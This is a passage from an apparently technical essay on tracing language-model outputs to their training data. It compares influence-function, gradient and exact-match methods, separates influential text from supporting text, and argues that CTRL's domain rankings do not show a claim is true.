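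They also tried groups closer to real sources, using a dataset of sentence pairs in which each group contained the pairs written by one paid worker. The rank correlation with retraining was lower but still fairly high, between 0.77 and 0.86. The amount a worker wrote did not predict that worker's influence on the model's performance, and examples that improved results on one genre sometimes worsened them on another. A domain's size is therefore a poor guide to its influence, and the same domain could help the model with one text and hinder it with another.

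These results are for models with a single minimum, and Koh and colleagues left open whether the pattern would hold for neural networks.

### What the estimate measures in a neural network

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) found that influence function estimates agree poorly with the results of retraining in neural networks. The researchers trained five image classifiers on handwritten digits, repeatedly removed one random training example, and compared the estimated change in test loss with the change computed in several ways. The table gives the correlations.

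| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

They removed only 20 examples per network, so the low correlations are very uncertain, but the difference between the last column and the other two is clear. PBRF stands for proximal Bregman response function. It is the result of adjusting the finished model's parameters, θˢ, to minimise

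(1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢ(θ, θˢ) − ε ℓ(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

The first term penalises changes in the model's predictions on the training data. The second rewards a worse fit to the removed example z, weighted by ε. The third keeps the parameters close to their previous values, and λ controls how close. The formula does not involve retraining the model from scratch.

Bae and colleagues found that influence estimates disagree with retraining mostly because the two methods answer different questions. A neural network has many minima, so training from scratch can end somewhere quite different from the finished model. The damping constant in the influence calculation keeps the parameters near their old values, while retraining has no such constraint. Developers also usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so further training changes the model even if the data stays the same. The approximations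 in the calculation caused much smaller errors. In a small two-layer language model, stopping training early contributed most to the disagreement.

They argue that the PBRF is still useful for jobs such as finding mislabelled examples, and I see no reason to doubt it.

The PBRF measures how the model's prediction would change if someone adjusted the finished model to fit Wikipedia's texts worse while changing its other behaviour as little as possible. This is the wrong quantity for the Nebraska sentence, where the question is whether the model would have learned the fact without training on Wikipedia.

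The problem got worse as Bae and colleagues removed a larger share of the training examples. The straight-line estimate moved much further from the PBRF, and the gap between retraining from scratch and retraining from the finished model also grew. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) extends the PBRF to groups of training examples, but it measures accuracy against the group PBRF, so a method could match that reference perfectly and still wrongly predict the effect of retraining without a domain.

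### Training runs differ even on the same data

Two models trained on identical data are rarely the same, because they start from different random parameters and receive the data in a different order. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that data influence should therefore compare two sets of possible models. Averaged over training runs, the influence of a domain is

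mean influence = E[log p(x | c, θ(D))] − E[log p(x | c, θ(D₋ⱼ))]

where E is the average over runs.

An average over training runs can hide changes in how much the predictions vary. In a small curve-fitting experiment, removing one data point shifted the average prediction most, while removing another barely shifted the average but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. Similarly, nearly every run might learn about Nebraska's legislature with Wikipedia in the data, but only some might without it. A single retrained model would then show either a large effect or none, depending on chance.

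Mlodozeniec and colleagues think that this randomness explains some of the poor agreement between influence functions and retraining. Removing one example changes the model so little that the difference between two runs is mostly noise. Suppose a text's log-probability varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5. Detecting an effect of 0.1 at two standard errors would take about 200 runs with the data and 200 without it. An effect of 5, like Wikipedia's in the Nebraska example, would be obvious from one run of each. Noise is therefore less of a problem for whole domains than for single texts, although the straight-line estimate is less accurate for whole domains.

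They also give a better justification for influence functions in neural networks. One can calculate how a small change in an example's weight would affect every step of a training run, and therefore the final parameters. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this calculation approaches the influence function as training continues, except for movement in directions where the loss is flat. In a test on a small dataset about the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two reached about 90% late in training. The proof concerns small changes in weight, so it doesn't justify summing influences over a large domain.

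Matlin and colleagues discuss an example of how this can go wrong in a language model. Coalson and colleagues estimated how much each document influenced toxic output in a model with 160 million parameters. Dropping the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half of them reduced it by 33% but raised perplexity by 21%. The document scores had combined the influence of toxic passages with that of common function words and a few unusual tokens in harmless text. Penalising selected tokens during training worked much better, reducing toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level. A domain is much larger than a document, so its total could mix even more unrelated effects.

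### Starting from the generated text

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, reverse the procedure. They train the finished model briefly on the generated text and look for training passages whose loss changes. Their method, DABGO, works like this:

1. Make two copies of the finished model.
2. Train one copy for ten steps to make the generated text more probable, and the other for ten steps to make it less probable.
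3. Calculate the loss of every training passage under both copies.
4. Rank the passages by the absolute difference between the two losses.

In symbols, the score of a training passage z for a generated text x is

score(z, x) = |ℓ(z, θ₋) − ℓ(z, θ₊)|

where θ₋ are the parameters of the copy that makes x more probable and θ₊ those of the other copy. Each training step uses the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which limits changes to parameters that matter for the rest of the training data. For small steps, the difference between the losses is proportional to ∇ℓ(z)ᵀ F⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x), where F is the Fisher matrix. This is the influence function's product with F in place of H, so the method is less of a departure than it looks and probably shares many of the same limits.

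Berdoz and colleagues tested DABGO on two small GPT-2-type models. One was trained on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts, where the style is fairly uniform and the facts vary. The other was trained on 2 million tokens of Project Gutenberg books, where style varies much more. To check a ranking, they trained the original model for one step on the top-ranked passages and measured the percentage change in the generated text's probability. A larger change suggests the passages matter more for that text.

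| Method | Wikipedia, top passage | Wikipedia, top 20 | Gutenberg, top passage | Gutenberg, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 1.6 | 8.9 | 42.9 | 42.8 |
| BM25 | 159.1 | 68.3 | 75.7 | 104.4 |
| Gecko, which compares meanings | 43.5 | 14.5 | 127.5 | 258.5 |
| DABGO | 133.8 | 76.7 | 98.3 | 470.7 |

For the Wikipedia model, simple word matching found a better single passage than DABGO, but DABGO did better for every larger group tested. TrackStar, another gradient-based method, was barely better than random on Wikipedia. On Gutenberg, DABGO's advantage was much larger for 20 passages, perhaps because imitating a style draws on many passages at once. Training in both directions helped. With the top three Wikipedia passages, the score was 83.4 using only the copy trained to make the text less probable, 22.5 using only the copy trained to make it more probable, and 101.2 using both.

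The test has some weaknesses. It measures the effect of adding training on the passages, whereas data influence concerns the effect of removing them. It also counts a fall in the text's probability as much as a rise. For Gutenberg, one training step on a random passage already changes the probability by about 43%, so a large change there is weaker evidence of influence than it seems.

Berdoz and colleagues therefore ran a more direct check on four texts from the Gutenberg model. For each text, they removed the top 20, 50 or 100 passages, at most 0.6% of the data, and retrained the model from scratch. The loss on the generated texts was consistently higher after removing DABGO's passages than after removing those chosen by the other methods. This is good evidence that DABGO's ranking identifies passages that influence the generated text, although four texts is a very small sample.

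The method can score anything from single tokens to whole collections because it needs only a loss under each copy of the model. Berdoz and colleagues demonstrate it for passages and tokens. Scoring a domain would require adding up the scores of its passages. In the counting model, the effects of A's copies of the sentence and of its other sentences cancelled, so adding absolute values would give A a large score even though removing it changes nothing. Taking the absolute value after the addition would avoid this, but neither version accounts for interactions between passages, as Berdoz and colleagues acknowledge.

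### Questions and costs

The table compares the methods for a single text and a model like CTRL.

| Quantity | Question | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Label influence | How much more probable is the text under one code than another? | Two short forward passes |
| Domain posterior | Which code makes the text most probable, compared with the others? | About 50 short forward passes |
| Data influence by retraining | How probable would the text be if the model had trained without the domain? | About two weeks on 256 cores per domain, for each run |
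| Influence function, summed over a domain | How would a slight reduction in the domain's weight change the finished model's prediction? | An approximate Hessian, plus a gradient for every training text in the domain |
| DABGO | Which training passages have a loss that changes along with the text's? | Two passes over all the training data |

Going through CTRL's 140 GB of training data twice would take roughly 200 million forward passes of 256 tokens each, if an average token takes up five bytes, and each new generated text would require repeating them. Retraining takes far more compute at the start, but the retrained models can then score any number of texts.

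One could test how often the domain with the highest posterior is also the domain whose removal from the training data lowers a text's probability most. Measuring the effect of removal requires retraining the model without each domain, which would be more practical with a smaller model. One could train a labelled model on ten domains, then train ten more with one domain missing from each, and repeat everything with several random starts. The two methods could then be compared on a few thousand generated texts, both for whole sentences and for the words that carry a fact.

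## Influential text is often not supporting text

A document supports a claim if it states or entails the claim, whether or not any language model was trained on the document. Support therefore differs from data influence. It also differs from resemblance, since DataDignity's anti-documents resemble an article but don't support the answer.

### A test for support

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, give a definition of support for generated text. They call the relation attribution, but it has nothing to do with ranking domains. A source P supports a sentence s if a typical listener would, with a chosen level of confidence, agree that

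"According to P, s"

P must be something specific, such as a paragraph of a Wikipedia article, and the system must supply it along with the sentence.

The sentence also has to make sense on its own. "He was 25 years old" doesn't identify the person, and "George Harrison was 25 years old" doesn't say when. Annotators therefore judge what the sentence means in its conversation, for example that Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. A paragraph saying that he was born on 25 February 1943 and the album was released in November 1968 supports this claim, although it never mentions his age. So a document can support a claim without sharing many words with it.

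The test concerns only what follows from P. If the paragraph wrongly gave Harrison's birth year as 1944, it would support the claim that he was 24. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoid judging whether statements are factual, and leave source quality to a separate measure.

### Finding the sentences that taught a model a fact

In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) tried to identify the training examples that taught a model a particular fact. To get facts with known sources, they further trained a pretrained model, mT5, on sentences from Wikipedia abstracts with the facts marked. They selected facts that the model got wrong before this training but right after it, and treated every sentence stating such a fact as a true source of it.

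They compared three ways of ranking the sentences. BM25 matches words in the question with words in each sentence and never uses the model. TracIn compares the gradient of the question with the gradient of each training sentence at several points in training. The third method compares the model's internal states for the question and each sentence.

The main measure was the mean reciprocal rank, which is the inverse of the first true source's rank, averaged over all questions. A source in first place scores 1, one in second place scores 0.5 and one in tenth place scores 0.1. BM25 scored 0.78, the better version of TracIn scored 0.62 and the internal states scored 0.64. Combining the last two methods gave 0.68.

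The comparison even favoured the methods that use the model. Scoring every sentence would have taken too much computation, so each method ranked a small set of candidates that always included all the true sources. BM25 would have scored the same on the full collection, but the other methods might have done worse.

Word matching had a different advantage, because a question and its source usually contain the same names. Akyürek and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 5,000 invented entities, each with four names, such as "4-entity" and "entity-IV". TracIn then scored 1.00 and BM25 scored 0.88.

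The invented facts also avoided a problem called saturation. When a model already predicts a text well, the gradient for that text is close to zero, which gives gradient methods little signal. mT5 had already been trained on all of Wikipedia, so it may have partly learned many of the real facts.

### Do the supporting sentences teach the fact?

The 2022 test assumes that a model learns a fact from the sentences that state it. *TRAK* (2023), which introduces a gradient-based method of the same name, checks this assumption using a smaller version of mT5 and the same collection of facts. BM25 was again better at finding the sentences that state a fact, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.77 against 0.42 for TRAK.

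The researchers then removed different sets of abstracts from the additional training data, repeated the training, and tested the model on 50 facts it had answered correctly. The table gives averages over eight models.

| Abstracts removed | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Those TRAK ranked as most influential | 34% |
| Those marked as stating the facts | 12% |
| Those BM25 ranked as most similar | 10% |

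Removing the supporting abstracts had only about a third of the effect of removing those TRAK selected. Some abstracts may state a fact without being labeled as supporting it, but the researchers doubt that such errors explain so large a difference. The model's earlier training on Wikipedia may also have helped it recover some facts.

They suggest two other explanations. The model may combine facts. For example, it may work out which country has the largest pyramid from one sentence that places the pyramid in Giza and another that places Giza in Egypt. Neither sentence supports the answer alone, but together they do under Rashkin and colleagues' definition, which allows P to have several parts. The model may also copy a pattern. It may learn to call someone from Korea "Korean" from a sentence that calls someone from Bulgaria "Bulgarian", even though that sentence doesn't support the answer.

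### TrackStar and a full pretraining dataset

These experiments traced facts only to a short period of additional training. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) made the comparison for all of a model's training data. They trained their largest model, which had 8 billion parameters, on C4, a collection of 365 million passages of web text totaling 160 billion tokens.

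Their method, TrackStar, converts each training passage and each question with its answer into a list of numbers:

1. Calculate the gradient of the loss. For a question, only the tokens of the answer count towards the loss.
2. Divide each number in the gradient by its typical size, so that a few parameters with large gradients do not dominate.
3. Compress the result to 65,536 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves how similar two gradients are.
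4. Reduce the directions that many texts share, such as those that reflect the fixed wording of the questions.
5. Scale the list to length one.

If g(z) is the list for a training passage and g(q) is the list for a question with its answer, the score is

score(z, q) = g(z) · g(q)

This is a version of the influence function in which steps 2 and 4 approximate the inverse Hessian. A higher score means the two gradients point in more similar directions. The lists for C4 take up 87 terabytes, but they can be reused for new questions.

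Chang and colleagues used 5,415 factual prompts, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:", with the correct answer "USA". A passage counted as supporting if a separate language model judged that three consecutive sentences in it entailed the fact. They measured support with the mean reciprocal rank of the first supporting passage. They also checked some of the model's judgements by hand and found errors in 13% of the passages it had marked as supporting and 11% of the others.

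They measure influence with the tail-patch score. They train the finished model for one step on a single retrieved passage and record how much the probability of the answer changes. If the probability rises from 0.40 to 0.42, the passage scores 2 percentage points. They average the scores over the top ten passages for each question.

| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Supporting passage in top ten | Tail-patch score |
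|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| Gecko, which compares meanings | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54 |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11 |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that support the answer, but a training step on TrackStar's passages had about 2.5 times the effect of one on BM25's. The tail-patch score, which measures this effect, favours TrackStar because TrackStar uses the finished model's gradients, and these are a natural way to predict what one more training step will do. Like the DABGO test, it adds training instead of removing data. The retraining experiment in *TRAK* did remove data, and its results also showed that influential text often isn't supporting text.

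Chang and colleagues ran another test on 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia abstracts, in which the sentences stating each fact were marked. Training on these supporting sentences raised the probability of the answer by an average of 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for the ten sentences TrackStar ranked highest. This comparison is slightly unfair to TrackStar because its average includes its tenth choice, while a fact has only 2.5 supporting sentences on average. With one supporting sentence and one TrackStar sentence per fact, the increases were 0.89 and 1.90, so the supporting sentence had less than half the effect.

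In the same test, the TRAK method scored much better with a small set of candidates. Its mean reciprocal rank was 0.401 when it searched for the supporting sentences among about 300 others, but 0.001 when it searched all 19.6 million sentences.

### What the influential passages contain

For facts that appeared between 100 and 1,000 times in C4, close to 40% of TrackStar's top ten passages supported the answer. Another 40% or so mentioned at least part of one of the two names in the fact. Chang and colleagues' examples suggest several reasons why these passages scored highly:

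- **A name that suggests an answer.** For the prompt that asks where Alemayehu Shumye died, the answer is Addis Ababa. The top passage is about a politics professor in California named Alemayehu Mariam, who writes about Ethiopia. The model may be guessing the city from the first name.
- **A similar relation.** For Disneyland, named after Walt Disney, the top passage explains that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw.
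- **A step towards the answer.** For the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the top passage says that he was born in Amsterdam. This makes Dutch likely but does not entail it.
- **Nothing obvious.** For the city where Cadillac was founded, the top passage advertises a podcast about comics.

TrackStar probably retrieved the podcast by mistake. Chang and colleagues note that gradient methods sometimes retrieve long or repetitive passages with little connection to the question. The other examples could be real influences. A model trained on text with many Ethiopian names near "Addis Ababa" will give that city a higher probability for any Ethiopian name, and will often be right.

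They also searched for passages that influenced the model's answers to 1,592 questions it got wrong according to the dataset. For 28.5% of these questions, at least one of the top ten passages supported the model's answer. Many of these answers turned out to be correct. The model had called Ricky Gervais an actor when the dataset listed him as a comedian, and had placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom when the dataset listed one in Australia. Far more of the influential passages matched only part of a name, which suggests that the model was often guessing.

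### Do influence and support converge?

TrackStar found supporting passages more easily for larger models and for models that had trained longer. Chang and colleagues conclude that better models rely more on text that states the fact. The result is also consistent with gradients becoming a more reliable guide to influence as a model improves, so that TrackStar finds supporting passages that were influential all along.

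Influential and supporting text also did not fully converge. For the 8-billion-parameter model, which answered 32.4% of the full set of questions correctly, supporting sentences had less than half the effect of TrackStar's choices. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Ruis and colleagues on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. Today's best models are much more capable than these, so the gap may now be smaller, but the trend is too short to estimate by how much.

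### Removing facts and looking for their sources

Sindlinger and colleagues also used their retraining experiments to test influence functions. After finding which facts a model failed to learn without the relevant text, they checked whether influence functions applied to the original model would find that text.

They took the facts from a multiple-choice benchmark with questions such as which country a city is the capital of. One model trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia and another on 5.6 billion tokens from Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text. They considered only facts whose two entities appeared together at least ten times in the training data. To remove a fact, they deleted every sentence that mentioned both entities. If an entity had fewer than 30,000 mentions, they also deleted the sentences that mentioned it without the other.

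To find text that favours the right answer over a wrong one, they ranked each training sentence z by

ΔI(z) = I(z, s⁺) − I(z, s⁻)

where I is the estimated influence, s⁺ is the correct statement and s⁻ is the same statement with a wrong answer. For "Paris is in France", s⁻ might be "Paris is in Germany". A sentence that makes both statements equally more probable scores zero.

A sentence counted as correct only if it mentioned both entities. At most 35% of the top ten sentences were correct for the Common Corpus model, and at most 26% for the Wikipedia model. The same methods did much better on some grammatical rules, with up to 86% correct for sentences such as "There are few cars".

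For the Wikipedia model, Sindlinger and colleagues also sorted the top ten sentences from K-FAC, one of the three influence methods they tested. Of these sentences, 66% mentioned only one of the two entities and 19% mentioned both. Fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." made up 22%, a group that overlaps with the other two. The researchers attribute the fragments to scaling every gradient to the same length, which makes a single name count for more in a very short text.

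Mentioning both entities is only a rough sign of support. "She moved from Paris to the south of France" mentions Paris and France but does not support the fact that Paris is the capital. "It is the capital of France" mentions only France, but it supports the fact if it appears in an article about Paris. The 19% could therefore be higher or lower than the true share of supporting sentences.

The standard for a correct result was also stricter than the rule for removing text. If an entity was rare, the removed text included sentences that mentioned only that entity, so these sentences may have helped the model learn the fact, but they would still count as wrong results. Some of the 66% may therefore be real influences.

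### How much did the removal affect?

The main weakness of the factual experiment is that removing the relevant sentences lowered accuracy on the selected facts by only 3.7 points, from 18.8%, in the Common Corpus model and by 3.2 points, from 20.5%, in the Wikipedia model. If a model can still answer a question after the relevant sentences are removed, there is no reason to expect an influence function to identify those sentences as the source.

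Sindlinger and colleagues dealt with this by testing influence only on facts that the original model had learned and the retrained model had not, which left 52 facts for the Common Corpus model and 261 for the Wikipedia model. But even these facts may not all depend on the removed text. The original Wikipedia model got about 660 of the 3,221 facts right. If the retrained model got 261 of these wrong and the total fell by only about 100, it must have got roughly 160 facts right that the original had got wrong.

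Some of these gains have a good explanation. For example, removing most mentions of Warsaw makes the model less likely to name it as the capital of the Czech Republic. But the two models also saw their data in different orders, and each was trained only once. If chance produced many of the 160 gains, it could have produced a similar number of losses. Influence functions would then fail on those lost facts because the removed sentences did not cause the losses.

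Several more runs of each model would show which losses are consistent. The models are also small, GPT-2-type models, and the search covered a sample of 5 million ordinary sentences plus the removed ones. The 35% and 26% figures are therefore better evidence of how well current methods recover facts in small models than of how often influential text supports a claim in general.

### Finding exact matches

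A simpler approach searches the training data for the same words as the model's output, without using gradients. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for the OLMo models, whose developers at the Allen Institute for AI publish all their training data. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the system searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

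The system processes an answer in five steps:

1. Find every stretch of the answer that also appears word for word in the training data and is not part of a longer match. A match cannot continue past a full stop or a line break.
2. Keep the matches that are long or contain unusual words. The number it keeps is 5% of the number of tokens in the answer, so an answer of 458 tokens keeps 23 matches.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each match.
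4. Merge overlapping matches and combine results from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, using the user's prompt and the whole answer as the search terms.

The search is fast because the index lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow it. The program can look up a phrase as in a dictionary, without reading the whole collection. The first three steps take 4.5 seconds per answer on average.

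In an example from Liu and colleagues, OLMo generates the claim that the Space Needle in Seattle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and OLMoTrace finds the same words in the training data. To check the claim, a user can open the document, read the surrounding text and often follow a link to the original web page. Liu and colleagues recommend doing so because words can mislead out of context and some websites are unreliable.

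They also state that a match does not show that the document caused the answer, and that users should not treat it as supporting evidence or a citation. For example, a web page might contain the line "Only people who ignore the evidence still claim that global warming is a lie." That line includes the exact words of CTRL's example sentence but contradicts its claim, so the page would match without supporting it. The page might not have influenced the answer either, if the model learned the phrase from thousands of other pages.

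Liu and colleagues chose exact matches because they expected documents containing them to be likely influences. That is a reasonable starting point, but they did not test it by removing those documents and retraining. Their evaluation instead measured relevance on a scale from 0 to 3, and the top document averaged 1.82 when another language model graded it.

Exact matching can also miss the true source of a text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a preliminary test on code whose variables and functions had been renamed. Each changed name interrupts a match, so the longer pieces of code broke into short fragments that many documents contain. For pieces longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace's mean reciprocal rank was about 30 to 45 points lower, on a 100-point scale, than the comparison method's. Paraphrasing a factual claim would cause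 the same problem.

The words that match the training data may not include the claim. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applies OLMoTrace to answers to moral questions. Of the tokens that matched the training data, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% were in its explanation and about 1% were in the decision itself. The decision is presumably much shorter than the rest, which would explain some of the difference. But someone who sees many matches in an answer could wrongly assume that the training data contained the model's conclusion.

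### Poor estimates or a different way of learning?

The gap between influence and support could come from errors in the estimates, or from models learning facts partly from text that doesn't state them. If errors were the only cause, a perfect influence method would mostly return supporting text.

The methods clearly make errors. TrackStar sometimes returns irrelevant passages, and K-FAC returns fragments with a single name. On the Wikipedia sentences, a basic comparison of gradients had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.064, and TrackStar's corrections to the gradients raised this to 0.365. The perfect score on Akyürek and colleagues' invented facts shows that gradients can lead to supporting text when nothing else in the data could have taught the fact.

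But better estimates of influence would probably not eliminate the difference between influential and supporting text. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the corrections that found more supporting sentences also raised the tail-patch score, which measures the retrieved text's effect on the model, from 0.35 to 0.90 points. The supporting sentences alone still had a smaller effect than the text the corrected method retrieved. The experiment in *TRAK* is stronger evidence because its retrained models lost more facts without the influential abstracts than without the supporting ones, and that result does not depend on whether TRAK's scores are accurate estimates.

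When training data repeats a claim many times, each copy can have almost no influence even though it fully supports the claim, as with the Nebraska fact. Chang and colleagues found fewer supporting passages among the top results for the most common facts, and suggest that saturation may be part of the reason. An exact influence method would have the same difficulty, because each copy really does make little difference.

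The evidence therefore suggests that both causes contribute. The size of the gap depends on the method and the model, but even a perfect measure of influence would sometimes rank a passage about someone else named Alemayehu above one that states where Alemayehu Shumye died.

### From passages to whole domains

None of these studies added up influence or support over whole domains, so nobody has measured the gap between the two for domains. It could be larger or smaller than for single passages.

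A domain that doesn't support a claim could have more influence on it than one that does, because weak influences add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Wikipedia has two sentences stating where Shumye died, each raising the log-probability of "Addis Ababa" by 0.3. Suppose also that a news domain never mentions him but has 20,000 passages about the city, each raising the log-probability by 0.0001. The totals are 0.6 for Wikipedia and 2.0 for the news domain, so the news domain would have the larger data influence even though nothing in it supports the claim that he died there.

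The mismatch between influential and supporting text could be smaller for whole domains than for individual passages, because the same sources often contain both kinds of text. An encyclopedia that states where a person died probably also has articles on the city and on other people with similar names. If so, the most influential domain will often contain supporting text, even if its most influential passages don't support the claim. Removing a whole domain such as Wikipedia would also remove every copy of a fact within it, though copies in other domains would remain.

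One could reduce the effect of general mentions by changing the subject of the question. The news passages about Addis Ababa make that answer more probable for almost any Ethiopian, whereas the two Wikipedia sentences mainly affect the answer for Shumye. Subtracting a domain's influence on the answer for several other Ethiopians from its influence on the answer for Shumye would estimate its contribution to this particular fact. Sindlinger and colleagues' contrast changes the answer rather than the subject, so a passage that mentions only the right answer can still score highly.

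One could measure support by running an entailment model over each domain and counting the passages that support the claim. Comparing those counts with the effect of removing each domain would show how often the most influential domain also has the most supporting passages. For a labelled model like CTRL, the comparison could include the domain posteriors with almost no extra computation.

CTRL's ranking, however accurate, cannot establish support by itself, because it identifies a domain but no particular document. Rashkin and colleagues' test requires a specific source for P. A reader can check "According to Wikipedia, llamas belong to the family Bovidae" only by finding an article that says so, and the ranking doesn't indicate whether one exists.

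## Why an attributed domain does not show that a claim is true

CTRL's sentence would be false even if a Wikipedia article put llamas in the family Bovidae. Readers may still be tempted to think a claim is more likely to be true when Wikipedia or r/science ranks first among its attributed domains.

### The argument

The case against doing so has three premises:

1. The ranking depends only on the prior and on p(x|c), the probability of the text under each code.
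2. Training fits p(x|c) to the text in each domain, whether or not that text is true.
3. Many domains contain both a claim and its denial, often in similar words.

A claim and its denial can therefore have the same top domains. One of them must be false, so a shared ranking cannot show which is true.

The first premise is Bayes' rule. The second follows from CTRL's loss, which depends only on the text and its control code. For example, CTRL ranks the legal forum first for "My landlord is suing me for unpaid rent", and would do so whether the writer was a tenant with a court summons or someone who owns their home.

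The third premise comes from Keskar and colleagues, who report that contradictory statements often have the same attributed sources. They say this happens because competing claims often appear in the same contexts. On r/changemyview, for example, where people post opinions for others to challenge, one user may argue for a claim and another may argue against it in a separate post. Both posts would carry the same code.

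A claim and its denial usually share nearly all their words, and each shared word adds about the same amount to the margin in both. By the earlier estimate, the landlord sentence is about 3.3 times as probable under Legal as under Finance. If adding "not" left the other words' scores unchanged, Finance would come first only if "not" were more than about 3.3 times as probable under Finance as under Legal. Two contradictory sentences could therefore share a top domain even if that domain contained only one of them.

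In the earlier table, r/eli5 ranks first and r/science second for both "Global warming is a lie" and "Global warming is a real phenomenon" when the sentences lack full stops. This is only one pair, and Keskar and colleagues give no count to support the word "often". With full stops, the top domains differ and r/conspiracy appears only for "lie", so the ranking may sometimes separate a claim from its denial. But ranking domains for one sentence does not show whether its denial would get the same ranking. To measure how common the problem is, one could take a few hundred claims from a fact-checking dataset, write the denial of each, and count how often a claim and its denial have the same top domain.

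### Four difficult cases

A sentence can be true and still be typical of a conspiracy forum. The CIA secretly gave LSD to people without their consent in the 1950s and 1960s, and a US Senate hearing in 1977 set out the evidence. An attribution method would probably rank r/conspiracy highly for a sentence stating this, because secret government experiments are a favourite subject there. Anyone who took that ranking as a sign of falsehood would wrongly reject the sentence.

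In the opposite case, CTRL was given the code Wikipedia and the words "Anarchism is", and it generated a fluent article that credits Pierre-Joseph Proudhon with coining the word "anarchism" in his book *The Poverty of Philosophy*, dated 1844. Karl Marx wrote that book and published it in 1847 as an attack on Proudhon. The false sentence reads like an encyclopedia entry, including the date in brackets, so CTRL would very likely rank Wikipedia at or near the top of the sentence's possible source domains.

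With fiction, it is not even clear what the claim is. One of CTRL's samples under Horror begins with a narrator who was a little girl when her parents got divorced. The Horror code stands for r/nosleep, where people post invented stories as personal accounts, so nobody there is making a claim about a real family. On a relationships forum, the same words would be a claim about somebody's life, and might well be true. Ranking Horror first would suggest that the words sound like the start of a story, but a real person could have written them about her own childhood.

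A sentence can be true even if the claim it reports is false. "The leaflet said that the vaccine contains a microchip" is true if the leaflet did say so, although the vaccine contains no microchip. The attribution might rank news first among the domains, because newspapers often report claims in this form. A reader who trusts newspapers could then believe the claim about the microchip, even though newspapers had only repeated it, perhaps to refute it.

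### Topic, stance and belief

The top-ranked domain does not have to agree with the text. CTRL ranks the pregnancy forum r/babybumps first and r/childfree, a forum for people who do not want children, second for "I just want to be a fun aunt. I'm not interested in babies."

The speaker's attitude fits r/childfree much better than r/babybumps. But the attitude depends largely on the word "not", while the topic affects the probability of several words, and the ranking adds them all up. Pregnant women on r/babybumps might also quote relatives who say this sort of thing in order to complain about them. The ranking fits either explanation, and neither implies that expectant parents are uninterested in babies.

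Confusing topic with belief does more harm with another published prompt, "I don't think women should be allowed to vote." CTRL ranks r/christianity first, r/atheism second and r/unpopularopinion third. Saying that the users of r/christianity hold this view would be a serious accusation, and r/atheism's second place is a reason to doubt it, because the two forums have opposite outlooks but discuss many of the same subjects. Users of both may argue about how religions treat women, and may quote such opinions to condemn them.

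The beginning of the sentence may also affect the attribution more than the end. If Christians on r/christianity debate whether women should preach, the words "I don't think women should be allowed to" could be fairly common there. Suppose this opening has a log-probability of −20 under r/christianity and −22 under r/unpopularopinion, and that "vote" then adds −4 and −3 (all invented numbers). The totals are −24 and −25, so r/christianity ranks first, even though "vote" is 2.7 times as probable after this opening under r/unpopularopinion.

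Keeping the code fixed and comparing the probability of the sentence with that of its denial would not reliably measure belief either, because people rarely post what everyone around them takes for granted. A forum whose users all support votes for women might contain hardly any sentences saying so, and more that mention the opposite view to attack it. To find out what a community believes, someone has to read its posts or survey its members. Keskar and colleagues similarly call the ranking "a descriptive tool" and advise against using it for normative claims.

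### Reliable sources are usually right

A defender of the ranking could accept all this and still object that some sources are more reliable than others. An encyclopedia makes fewer false claims than a conspiracy forum, so a text that probably comes from the encyclopedia is more likely to be true. People sensibly reason this way when they believe a weather service over a stranger.

Let r_c be the share of true claims in domain c. The defender's estimate is

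P(true|x) = Σ P(c|x) r_c, summed over every domain c

Suppose a text has a posterior probability of 0.7 for Wikipedia and 0.3 for r/conspiracy, and that the domains' reliabilities are 0.95 and 0.40 (all figures are invented). The estimated probability that the text is true is then 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.785, or about 79%.

Suppose a claim and its denial both have a posterior of 1 for a domain with a reliability of 0.9. The formula gives each a 0.9 chance of being true. These chances sum to 1.8, but they should sum to 1 because exactly one of the two is true.

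The problem can also arise when the posteriors differ. If every domain on the list is right more than half the time, the formula gives every text a probability above 0.5. The probabilities of any two contradictory texts then add up to more than 1, even if the texts have different top domains.

The mistake lies in how r_c enters the formula. The laws of probability give

P(true|x) = Σ P(c|x) P(true|x, c)

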